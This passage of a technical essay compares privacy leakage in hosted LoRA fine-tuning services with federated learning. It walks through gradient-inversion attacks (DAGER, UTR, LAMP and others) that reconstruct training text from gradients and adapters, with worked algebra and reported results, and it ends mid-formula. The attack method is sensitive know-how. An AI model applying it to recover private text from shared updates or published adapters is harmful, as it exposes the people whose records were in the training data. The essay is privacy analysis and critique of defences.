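# Data and model leakage in hosted fine-tuning: lessons from federated learning

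## What is shared in federated learning, and what in hosted fine-tuning?

In hosted fine-tuning, a company uses its own machines to train an existing AI model further on a customer's data. The customer gets a model adapted to its own contracts, support tickets or program code. Federated learning is an older way to train on other people's data, in which the data stay where they are, on phones or in hospitals, and only the changes that training makes to the model are sent to a central server. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, partly to protect privacy, but later research showed that an observer can often reconstruct some of the data from those changes. Hosted fine-tuning moves similar objects between companies, their customers and strangers, so the attacks on federated learning are a natural starting point for studying what it leaks. How far the comparison holds depends on which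 party has which object, which differs considerably between the two arrangements.

### Training and the federated round

A language model is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training scores those predictions with a loss. For text, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

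The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − ηg

Here w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over a very large body of text produces a pretrained model, called the base model. Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a much smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. The gradient depends on the examples in the batch, and every leak in federated learning starts from that dependence. Changing one word of one example changes many of the gradient's entries.

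One round of federated learning goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model w to a group of participants, the clients.
2. Each client k trains the model on its own n_k examples, for one step or for many, and arrives at its own version w_k.
3. Each client returns its update, Δ_k = w_k − w.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to w.

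Suppose two hospitals take part, one with 100 records and one with 300. Training at the smaller hospital would raise some parameter by 0.04, and training at the larger one would lower it by 0.02. The server weights each change by the hospital's share of the records, computes ¼ × 0.04 − ¾ × 0.02, and lowers the parameter by 0.005. This process may repeat for hundreds of rounds.

The server never receives a record, but it receives each hospital's update separately unless a cryptographic protocol prevents that. It also has the model each hospital started from, because it sent that model. If a hospital took a single step, its update is −η times the gradient, and a server that has η can divide by −η to recover the gradient. Reconstructing training examples from a gradient is called gradient inversion. The hospitals can also observe each other, but less directly, because each sees the averaged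 model, which mixes the other's contribution with its own.

### The adapter

Most hosted services don't retrain all of a model's parameters. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, writes the method as

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, B and A are two thin matrices, and γ is a constant. Training changes only B and A, which together make up the adapter. If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, with 65,536 parameters each. The adapter for this matrix has 131,072 parameters, one for every 128 in W.

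That saving explains much of how the industry works. As Schulman points out, one server can keep many customers' adapters in memory with a single copy of the base model and serve all those customers at once, and adapters are quick to move between machines. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

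A small file can still hold a lot about its training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* gives a very rough rule that LoRA trains well as long as the adapter has at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it has to learn. By that rule, the single matrix above would be enough for some 130,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. The rule is about training quality and doesn't measure memorisation, but an adapter that meets it has, on paper, at least one parameter available for every token.

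A customer can also fold the adapter into the base model. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* explains, this means multiplying B by A, scaling the product by γ (alpha divided by the rank), and adding it to the original weights. The merged checkpoint is an ordinary full-size model that needs no separate adapter. Merging hides very little if the base model is public, since anyone with the merged checkpoint can subtract the public weights and recover γBA, up to rounding. The exception is heavy rounding, which can erase the adapter's changes. According to the notes for a published adapter, *Inkling Small Hemlock SFT LoRA*, its publisher, hemlang, keeps part of it separate because the base model's weights there are rounded to four bits. The adapter's changes are smaller than one rounding step, so merging would have erased them.

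### Three kinds of service

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training, the customer supplies the data, and outsiders may later get hold of the adapter or query the finished model. What each of the three receives depends on the type of service.

In a closed-weight API, the provider does not release the model's parameters. OpenAI has run a prominent service of this kind. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations (OpenAI suggests starting with fifty), picks a base model and starts a job. When the job ends, the customer gets a results file and a model ID to use in requests to the fine-tuned model. OpenAI also saves checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, each with its loss and accuracy on held-out validation data. The customer can query these checkpoints by name but never receives their weights.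 OpenAI recommends the earlier checkpoints when a model first improves and then memorises its dataset, and a customer worried about leaks would have the same reason to deploy one. An optional setting, described in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, sends the metrics outside OpenAI to Weights and Biases, a company whose software tracks training runs.

**Training APIs for open-weight models.** An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download, so the provider has no base model to protect and can hand over the trained weights. Tinker, a service of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, works this way. The customer writes a short script that runs on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists the calls that pass the heavy work to the company's machines:

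- `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and a loss function. Tinker computes the gradient and adds it to a running total.
- `optim_step` uses that total to update the adapter.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `save_state` stores the adapter, along with what the training algorithm needs in order to resume later.

Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial for Tinker trains a model to turn English into Pig Latin with seven examples, such as "banana split" and "anana-bay plit-say". The script converts each pair into token numbers and marks which tokens belong to the answer. In each of six training steps, it sends the batch to Tinker with `forward_backward` and then calls `optim_step`. According to the company's documentation, Tinker returns the log-probability of every token, from which the script calculates the loss. The gradient stays on Tinker's machines, whereas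 in a federated round the client sends the gradient and keeps its text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) tells customers that "your data and training loop stay under your control". Customers do have control in that nothing moves until their code sends it, but the data they send is not secret from the provider. The examples arrive as token numbers, which anyone with the model's public tokenizer can turn back into text.

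Custom loss functions bring hosted fine-tuning a little closer to federated learning, because the customer sends gradients to the provider. Fireworks AI, for example, returns log-probabilities to the customer, whose own code computes the loss and sends back gradients so that Fireworks can finish the calculation. These gradients are taken with respect to the log-probabilities and amount to about one number per token, and the provider already has the tokens themselves.

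In a sample listing in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint*, a saved checkpoint for generating text takes up 102 MB and one for resuming training takes up 306 MB. The threefold difference is consistent with Adam, the training algorithm in the tutorial, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, including an average of recent gradients. A training checkpoint therefore holds more information than the adapter alone, so a customer has reason to guard it more closely.

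**Adapter marketplaces** are sites where people publish trained adapters for others to download or use. The Hugging Face Hub is the main public one. A single Tinker command uploads an adapter there, to a private repository unless the customer asks for a public one. Thinking Machines Lab also lets the owner of a training run publish a checkpoint on Tinker itself and withdraw it later, but withdrawing it doesn't remove copies that others have already made. An upload usually includes a description called a model card. The example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Publish to HuggingFace Hub* has fields for the base model and the training datasets. Ordinary users need this information, but an attacker can also use it to learn which base model to load and what kind of text to look for.

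### Where the market stands

Closed-weight fine-tuning is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so any information that can be extracted by querying them will remain exposed after the last job has run.

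Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, has moved more slowly. Its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) promised existing customers that they could keep fine-tuning both models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027.

Training services for open-weight models have grown. Tinker started in October 2025 with 14 text-only models. By October 2026 Thinking Machines Lab had added more than 20 others, and the models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a division of labour much like Tinker's for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer writes the training loop and owns the resulting model, while Together runs the infrastructure. This shift matters for leakage because more customers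 now hold a file of trained weights, which they can copy, publish or lose, whereas customers of a closed-weight API can only query their model by name.

### What Tinker promises on privacy

In its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab commits not to use customer content to train or fine-tune models or otherwise improve its technology, and not to share it with third parties so that they can improve theirs. The company encrypts personal data in storage and in transit, requires multi-factor authentication on the systems that process it, and keeps audit logs. The October 2026 announcement adds single sign-on, finer control over staff permissions, and private network connections. Inside a customer's organisation, access to data and training runs depends on project membership.

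Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review customer content, by machine or by hand, to check that customers comply with its rules and for other safety purposes. Its authorised subcontractors include Google Cloud for computing and OpenAI for content moderation. Its standard terms bar customers from uploading health, financial and other sensitive information, so a hospital or a bank would have to leave out the records whose leakage would do the most harm, or negotiate a separate enterprise agreement.

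The provider's terms cover its own conduct and access to its systems, but not what an adapter reveals once the customer has downloaded or published it. They don't limit how much the trained weights may depend on any single record, as differential privacy would. They leave the customer responsible for the dataset, including its lawful use, which is reasonable and probably common. But the customer who decides to publish the adapter is often not the person whose letters or messages are in the training file, and encrypting the provider's disks doesn't protect that person after the adapter is released.

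### Who sees what

The table sets each federated role and message beside its nearest hosted counterpart.

| Federated learning | Hosted fine-tuning | Who sees what in the hosted case |
|---|---|---|
| Client, which holds data and trains on it | Customer, which holds data and uploads it | The customer sees its own data, the metrics, and the adapter or endpoint |
| Server, which sends out the model and averages updates | Provider, which trains, stores and often runs the model | The provider sees the data, the gradients and the finished weights |
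| Other clients in the same round | None in an ordinary job, since each customer trains its own adapter | Other customers see nothing unless the owner shares or publishes |
| Raw examples, which stay with the client | Training file or batches of tokens | Customer and provider, and possibly the provider's subcontractors |
| Current model, which goes to every client | Base model | Everyone, if the weights are open; only the provider, if they are closed |
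| Client's update | Gradient inside the provider's machines | The provider |
| Loss figures that clients report | Token log-probabilities, validation loss, accuracy | Provider and customer, plus any outside tracking service |
| Averaged model at the end of a round | Adapter, merged checkpoint or endpoint | Provider and customer, then anyone who downloads the weights or can query the model |

The main difference is in the row on raw examples. A federated server has to attack the updates to get the data. A hosting provider normally has the data already, in readable form, because the customer uploaded them, so it would gain nothing by inverting gradients computed from them. Customers instead rely on the provider's contract, access controls and reputation to prevent misuse.

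In hosted fine-tuning, the leak to explain is from the customer and provider to people who receive the adapter, the endpoint or the metrics. Those people usually see the result of many training steps over the whole dataset, whereas a federated server sees a fresh update from a few examples at a time. That result should therefore reveal less about any one example. But an outsider can study a downloaded adapter for as long as they like, and nobody can take it back. Hosted fine-tuning fully matches the federated setting only when the customer keeps the text on their own machines, as in split fine-tuning, where the customer runs some of the model's layers and the provider runs the rest.

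### Attacks and observers

Reconstruction means recovering training data, exactly or nearly, from something derived from it, such as a gradient, an adapter or a finished model's answers. For text, researchers commonly score an attack by the share of tokens or phrases it recovers.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the record and infers that it was if the loss is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on its own examples more than on others. Confirming membership can do harm even if the attack reveals no text. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a model only on letters about patients with one disease, confirming that a patient's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

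The usefulness of such an attack depends heavily on its false alarm rate. Suppose the clinic used 1,000 letters, and an attacker tests 100,000 letters that include them. A test that catches half of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 500 members and 990 non-members, so most flagged letters are non-members. If the false alarm rate drops to 0.01%, the test still flags 500 members but only about ten non-members. An attack's average accuracy does not show this difference, so careful studies report how many members an attack finds at a very low false alarm rate.

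Researchers also classify observers by how they behave. An honest-but-curious observer follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from whatever it receives. For example, a federated server might average the updates as agreed but keep a copy of each one to analyse. In the hosted case, this describes somebody who downloads a published adapter and examines it. A malicious server alters the model or the protocol so that the clients' updates reveal more. The nearest hosted equivalent is a publisher who tampers with a base model before a customer fine-tunes it, then waits for the customer to release the result.

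## How can a model update reveal the text it was trained on?

A client's update is a table of numbers that sums the contributions of every token in the batch. For several years researchers could recover only short or garbled text from such updates, but they can now often recover whole batches exactly. This is possible because the gradient of a linear layer, the most common part of a language model, consists of scaled copies of the layer's inputs.

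### The gradient of one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W to give an output y = Wx. During training, the computer works backwards from the loss to find how fast the loss would change if each output moved. Call this list of rates the error signal, δ. The weight in row i and column j multiplies x_j and adds the product to y_i, so moving that weight changes the loss at the rate δ_i × x_j. The gradient for one token is therefore a table of products, written δxᵀ, and the gradient for a batch is the sum of these tables over all its tokens t:

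G = Σ δ_t x_tᵀ

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a single token with input (2, 0, 1) and error signal (0.5, −1). The two rows of G are

0.5 × (2, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0.5)

−1 × (2, 0, 1) = (−2, 0, −1)

Every row of G is a multiple of the input, so an observer who has only G knows the input up to a scale factor. If the layer also has a bias, a number added to each output, the gradient of the bias is δ. The observer can then divide the first row of G by 0.5, the first entry of δ, to recover the input exactly.

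Now add a second token with input (0, 1, 1) and error signal (1, 1). The rows become

(1, 0, 0.5) + (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1.5)

(−2, 0, −1) + (0, 1, 1) = (−2, 1, 0)

Each row is now a combination of the two inputs rather than a multiple of one, so both rows lie in the plane through those inputs and the origin. Because the rows point in different directions, they determine that plane, which is the set of vectors (a, b, c) with a + 2b = 2c.

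The observer can't determine the tokens from the plane alone but can test whether a guessed input lies on it. The true inputs, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both satisfy the plane's equation, each giving 2 = 2. The candidate (1, 0, 0) gives 1 = 0 and fails, so no token in the batch had that input. The candidate (2, 1, 2) gives 4 = 4 and passes because it is the sum of the two true inputs, although no token had that input.

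False alarms of this kind are much rarer in a real model. In the example, the plane takes up two of the three dimensions, and small whole numbers easily match by chance. In Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, each input is a list of 4,096 numbers. A batch of 100 tokens spans at most 100 of those dimensions, so a token that wasn't in the batch would have to satisfy at least 3,996 separate equations to pass the test.

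The test works only if the tokens' error signals are linearly independent. If the second token's error had been (1, −2), twice the first, both rows would have been multiples of (2, 2, 3), and the update would have revealed only that combination of the inputs. The batch must also have fewer tokens than each input vector has numbers. In a layer with enough outputs, three independent tokens would span all three dimensions of the example, and every candidate would pass the test.

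### Gradient matching

The earliest attacks did not use this structure. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that an attacker could start from a random dummy example, compute its gradient on the shared model, and keep adjusting the dummy until its gradient matched the client's. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x′ and label y′ that minimise

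‖g(x′, y′) − g*‖²

where g* is the gradient that the client sent. A year later, Jonas Geiping and colleagues, in *Inverting Gradients*, compared the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them and got better reconstructions of images.

Text is harder to recover with this method than images because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually towards its true value, but can't do the same with a token. The right words in the wrong order may also produce a similar gradient. TAG, an attack from 2021, changed the distance measure to suit language models. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that TAG recovered up to half of the original tokens on average. LAMP, from 2022, alternates between adjusting the dummy vectors as before and reordering the tokens. It keeps the order that best combines a matching gradient with fluent text, using a second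 language model to score fluency.

Given the gradient of a single sentence, "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", LAMP produced "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". It recovered most of the content words but not the sentence itself. It recovered little of the text when the batch contained eight sentences.

Even those results may overstate how well the attacks work. In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang and Li examined the published code of gradient-matching attacks and found the same mistake in every implementation they checked. The code computed the client's gradient with the model in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the numbers inside the network (often 10%) to zero. A real client trains with dropout on, so its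 gradient depends on which numbers were set to zero, and the attacker doesn't know which ones were. When Wang and Li corrected the mistake, LAMP's reconstructions became much worse. They concluded that such attacks pose little threat to large language models in ordinary federated training.

That conclusion was fair for gradient matching, but whether it applies to later attacks depends on the model. Dropout on the first layer's input would also disrupt the span test, because the input would no longer equal any token's known vector. GPT-2 has dropout there by default, but the Llama models don't.

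### DAGER

The gradient from a few tokens has low rank because a few tokens can span only a few dimensions. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) used this property and was the first to recover whole batches of more than one example exactly. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, where the attacker can also list every possible input to the first layer and test them all, because the vocabulary is finite and the model is known.

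DAGER works on the attention layers, in which a model combines information from different positions in the text. Each attention layer has three matrices, called query, key and value, that multiply every token's vector. For a model that reads from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do, the attack goes like this:

1. Take the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer and compute the subspace that it spans.
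2. For every token in the vocabulary, at every position if position matters at this stage, compute the vector that the model would pass to this layer. Keep the token if its vector lies within 0.00001 of the subspace.
3. Build sentences from the surviving tokens. Add one token to a partial sentence, run the result through the first block of the model, and test the new vector against the gradient of the second attention layer, with a looser threshold of 0.001.
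4. Keep the extensions that pass, and stop when no sentence can grow any further.

The attacker uses the second layer to recover the word order and rule out most false candidates. The vector that reaches this layer at a given position depends on the token there and all the tokens before it, so "the dog bit" and "bit the dog" end in different vectors. Later tokens have no influence, so the attacker can reconstruct a sentence from left to right without trying every combination. In one test on GPT-2, with a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first layer cut the candidates for an opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer cut them to the 32 correct ones.

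Petrov and colleagues scored reconstructions with ROUGE-1, the percentage of single words that match the original, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighbouring words and so also measures order. Their main tests used CoLA, a set of example sentences from linguistics of typically four to nine words, and snippets of 10 to 27 words from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

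| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2, CoLA | GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | Llama 2 7B, CoLA | Llama 2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

LAMP scored 73.3 on GPT-2 with a single CoLA sentence and 8.9 with eight. The subspace attack's scores collapse in the GPT-2 columns because GPT-2's vectors have only 768 numbers. Sixty-four reviews contain more tokens than that, so the subspace fills the whole space and the test can no longer rule anything out. Llama 2 has room for over 4,000 tokens, so a bigger model leaks more to this attack. The attack can be slow, however, and a batch of 128 on Llama 2 took more than two hours.

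DAGER perfectly recovered a 512-token passage of a European Court of Human Rights case from GPT-2's gradient, while LAMP scored 10.1. DAGER has more trouble with encoders such as BERT, where every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences instead of building them up token by token. It still recovered a single sentence exactly from BERT's gradient, but its ROUGE-1 score fell to 37.1 when the gradient covered eight film reviews.

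Federated clients usually take several training steps before sending an update, but this hides surprisingly little of the text. The vectors that enter the first layer come from the embedding table, which lists one vector per token. If the client doesn't train that table, the inputs are the same at every step, and the sum of all the gradients lies in the same subspace as each of them. Deeper layers do change during training, but slowly. Petrov and colleagues still recovered 95.4% of the words after a client had made ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four. Raising the learning rate fivefold, which changes the deeper layers faster, lowered that to 84.2%.

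This argument assumes plain gradient descent, in which the change in the weights is a sum of gradients. Adam, the usual choice for fine-tuning, also divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's size. This generally moves the rows out of the subspace, so a server that receives only the changed weights from a client using Adam would have a harder problem than in these tests.

### What LoRA changes

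With a LoRA adapter, the layer computes y = Wx + γBAx, and the client sends gradients only for B and A. Let G again be the gradient that W would have had in full fine-tuning. The chain rule gives

gradient of A = γBᵀG = γ Σ (Bᵀδ_t) x_tᵀ

gradient of B = γGAᵀ = γ Σ δ_t (Ax_t)ᵀ

A is itself a linear layer, so the formula for its gradient has the same form as before. A takes the same inputs x and has r outputs, where r is the adapter's rank, and its error signal is γBᵀδ. Its gradient is therefore still made up of combinations of the inputs, but has only r rows. B's gradient is less useful to an attacker because A reduces each input to r numbers before it reaches B.

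LoRA training normally starts with B at zero so that the new adapter has no effect at first. This makes Bᵀδ zero, and therefore the whole gradient of A, so the first step changes only B. An observer who sees only the first update to a new adapter therefore cannot run the span test. For the next few steps, B may still have too little structure for A's gradient to have r independent rows.

The lasting obstacle is the number of rows, since r rows span at most r dimensions. If the batch has no more than r tokens, the rows can span all of their inputs, and the test works as before. With more tokens, the rows span only part of the space that the inputs span. The true inputs will generally lie outside that part, so the test rejects them. The test failed in the opposite way for GPT-2 on long batches, where the subspace was so large that wrong tokens passed.

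The two-token example shows this at rank 1. Let γ be 1 and let B be a column holding 1 and 1, so that Bᵀδ simply adds up a token's two error values. That gives −0.5 for the first token and 2 for the second, and A's gradient has a single row:

−0.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 2, 1.5)

A single row spans only a line, and neither true input is on it. B's gradient does not reveal the inputs either. If A is (1, 1, 0), the inputs enter B's gradient only as the numbers 2 and 1. Given the same error signals, a batch with the inputs (2, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 2) would have produced the same gradients for both A and B. An observer of this layer therefore cannot tell which batch the client had.

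Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER on LoRA and recovered about 95% of the words. But they used a rank of 256 and batches of four film reviews, roughly 100 words in total, which is well within the limit. They also trained the adapter for three passes over the data before attacking it. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that ranks in practice typically run from 1 to 64. At rank 16, the span test can handle a single short sentence. The MineGrad attack avoids the limit only because the server tampers with the model.

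An observer could raise this limit somewhat. A layer's query, key and value matrices all receive the same inputs, so if each has an adapter, the observer can stack the rows of the three A gradients to get up to 3r directions. At rank 16 that would be 48, enough for a couple of sentences but far too few for a batch of documents.

### UTR and bottleneck adapters

Besides LoRA, people also train bottleneck adapters, an older design that inserts small networks between the layers of a frozen model. Each adapter shrinks each token's vector, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and expands the result to the original size. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this design called UTR.

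UTR needs one adapter directly after the embedding table and another after a transformer layer. The shrinking part of each adapter is a linear layer with a bias, and UTR starts with the division from the first example, where dividing the gradient of a neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias gives the input. When several tokens activate the same neuron, the division gives a weighted average of their inputs. But dividing a row of the gradient by a number doesn't change its direction, so with many tokens this step amounts to the span test again, applied to the adapter instead of the attention layer.

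The attack then has two stages:

- **Word bag.** UTR passes every token in the vocabulary through the frozen embedding table and keeps those whose vectors lie in the span of the first adapter's gradient. This gives an unordered collection of tokens.
- **Sentences.** UTR joins these tokens one at a time. It throws out candidates that repeat a word, break grammatical rules or make little sense, and checks the rest against the gradient of the adapter deeper in the model. It keeps the best partial sentences at each step.

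For example, a client trained BERT on two sentences, "The child was never deceived" and "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family". The word bag contained whole words such as "child" and "persuaded" and fragments such as "dec", "med" and "ea". UTR reconstructed both sentences from these, except for the capital letters, which this version of BERT ignores.

Chen and colleagues tested UTR on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B, using sentences from CoLA and from two film-review datasets, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2. With one to eight sentences in a batch, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were at least 99 on every model and dataset. They tested batches of 16 to 128 sentences only on the two larger models. Scores for Qwen were perfect throughout. Scores for GPT2-Large were perfect on CoLA, but on the film reviews they were nearly perfect up to 32 sentences and zero at 64 and 128. UTR took about 100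 minutes on a graphics processor for the largest batch of reviews on GPT2-Large.

The adapter's width explains the sudden drop to zero better than GPT-2's left-to-right attention, which Chen and colleagues suggest as the cause, since Qwen also reads from left to right. In the main experiments, the bottleneck was half as wide as the model's own vectors, which makes 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and, by the paper's figures, 2,048 for Qwen. According to the paper's theory, the attack can identify at most as many tokens as the bottleneck has neurons. At about 20 words each, 64 reviews contain some 1,300 words, about twice the limit for GPT2-Large.

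By the same rule, though, some of the perfect scores are higher than they should be. A batch of 128 Rotten Tomatoes reviews has around 2,700 words, more than Qwen's 2,048 neurons. A repeated word counts only once in the word bag, which may bring the number of distinct tokens under the limit. Repetition doesn't lower the count for sentences, because a word's vector there depends on everything before it. In a separate test of adapter widths, UTR restored between 68% and 95% of sentences, which is still a serious leak. Narrower adapters leaked less.

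The comparison with older attacks is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues list the same scores for LAMP that Petrov and colleagues had published for full fine-tuning, but with the labels for BERT and GPT-2 swapped. DAGER's scores on BERT also match the published ones. These scores are therefore little evidence of how well either attack would work against adapters.

### UTR against noise and pruning

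Chen and colleagues also tried two defences. One limits the length of the gradient to 1 and adds random noise. At a noise level of 0.01, UTR recovered nearly everything. In their table, recovery was roughly 15% on BERT and GPT-2 and zero on Qwen at a level of 1.5, and below 2% on all three at 2.0. They write in the text that recovery fell below 2% at 1.0, which contradicts the table. Either way, noise somewhere between 1 and 2 stopped the attack.

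They argue that noise this strong makes the model useless, but their figures don't establish that. BERT's accuracy fell from 81.2% with almost no noise to 69.2% at a noise level of 10, which is at least five times the level needed to stop UTR. They give no accuracy for the levels in between, which a client would most want to know. Their server also adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients, which would not protect against a curious server because it has already seen each gradient without noise.

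Pruning, the other defence, sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, and it worked poorly. UTR still recovered 60% to 65% of the text when the client removed 90% of the entries, and about a quarter when it removed 99%. Recovery dropped below 5% only at 99.9%, which leaves hardly any gradient to train on. The large entries that survive pruning carry most of the information. Changes to the adapter had mixed effects. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function lowered recovery by about 15%, while deeper adapters cut it by about 80% for batches of 64 or more but by only 10% for smaller ones.

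UTR's most important limit is that it depends on wide bottlenecks and an adapter right after the embedding table. Some multilingual systems have an adapter there, but a LoRA adapter on the attention matrices has no equivalent. Chen and colleagues write that their attack "would not directly apply" to other methods of this kind. They also ran only the first two layers of each model, because they had a single consumer graphics card. UTR is good evidence that a small update can leak as much as a large one, but it doesn't show whether LoRA updates do.

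### Ordinary LoRA updates on long batches

In the remaining case, which matters most in practice, an honest-but-curious observer receives a normal LoRA update, with a rank of 64 or less, computed on thousands of tokens. As of December 2026, there seems to be no clear demonstration that such an observer can recover the text.

In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) test an attack at large ranks, 512 and 1024. They combine the gradients of A and B into an estimate of G and conclude that the token information visible to an attacker in a single step spans at most r dimensions, and often fewer in practice. They sort the vocabulary by distance from that subspace and keep the closest tokens, which gives an unordered set biased towards the tokens that influence the loss most. They then ask another language model to write plausible questions and answers from this set. This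 can reveal what a client's data are about, such as a particular illness, but the sentences are invented. They avoided ranks of 256 and below because their federated training was unstable there, so their results don't cover the ranks normally used.

*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It reports an attack that outperforms earlier ones with batches of up to 128 and still works with SLoRA, a variant of LoRA for federated learning, and with a federated form of bottleneck adapter. The attack returns to gradient matching but keeps the dummy vectors close to the span of the gradient. With small adapters, that span leaves many directions unconstrained, so many inputs would fit. The attack chooses among them by adding a penalty on those directions. To find the word order, it places one token at a time and keeps the one whose gradient agrees best with the client's.

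This result calls for caution. The penalty pulls each guess towards zero in the directions that the gradient doesn't show. This helps choose between guesses that fit the gradient equally well, but it can't recover the missing part of the input. Meerza and colleagues also extend the span property to LoRA because adapter layers are linear. The layers are linear, but the algebra above establishes the property only when the batch has no more tokens than the rank. If the attack succeeds on much larger batches, something else must explain it, perhaps matching the gradients of many layers at once.

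The text may well be recoverable, because the rank limits one particular test and not the information in the update. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so 2,000 tokens take about 34,000 bits. A rank-16 update for just one 4096-by-4096 matrix contains almost four times as many numbers as the text has bits. This doesn't prove that the text can be recovered, but it does show that a LoRA update is large enough to contain it. Attackers lack an efficient way to search for the text.

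ReCIT, an attack aimed at personal details rather than full text, combines tokens taken from the gradient with what the model has memorised. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested ReCIT with batches of 2, 16 and 128 and found that it extracted fewer details as the batch grew, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) changes the span test from a yes-or-no check into a distance to minimise, which makes the test more robust to noise, but it uses the same span.

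An observer who collects many updates may be able to recover more text than any of these tests suggest, because the limit of r directions applies to a single update. When a client trains on the same text again, B has changed, so A's gradient contains new combinations of the same first-layer inputs. A server that stored every update could in principle stack them until they span the whole batch, provided that the client's batches stay the same between passes. Most training code shuffles the examples between passes, so each update mixes in different text.

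## Can a provider fine-tune on data it never sees?

Several designs for hosted fine-tuning keep the customer's text away from the provider, much as federated learning keeps it away from the server. The customer can run some of the model's layers itself, train on a smaller stand-in for the model, or disguise the gradients it sends. It can also send encrypted text to hardware that the provider can't inspect. In each design, something computed from the text still reaches the provider or ends up in the finished adapter.

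### One step of split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, the customer usually runs the first and last few layers of the model, and the provider runs the large middle part. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 blocks of layers. The customer might take the embedding table, the first two blocks, the last two blocks and the output layer, leaving 28 blocks to the provider. One training step goes like this:

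1. The customer runs its text through the first layers and sends the provider the result, one vector per token. These vectors are called activations.
2. The provider runs the activations through the middle layers and sends back the new ones.
3. The customer runs the last layers, computes the loss, and works backwards to the point where the provider's activations came in. It sends the provider the gradient with respect to those activations.
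4. The provider continues backwards through the middle layers and returns the gradient at their input. The customer uses it to update the first layers.

The customer has to keep the last layers because the right answer at each position is the next token of the text, so a provider that computed the loss would need the text itself.

In split fine-tuning, the customer therefore sends the provider activations and a gradient. In one respect, both expose the customer's data more than a federated update does. A federated update mixes all the tokens in a batch, but the activations and gradient contain a separate vector for each token, in order, so a larger batch does not hide the tokens.

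The gradient points to the next token almost directly. Suppose the customer's last part were only the output layer, which holds one vector u_v for every token v in the vocabulary and gives that token the probability p_v. The gradient at one position, up to a constant factor, would be

g = Σ p_v u_v − u_next

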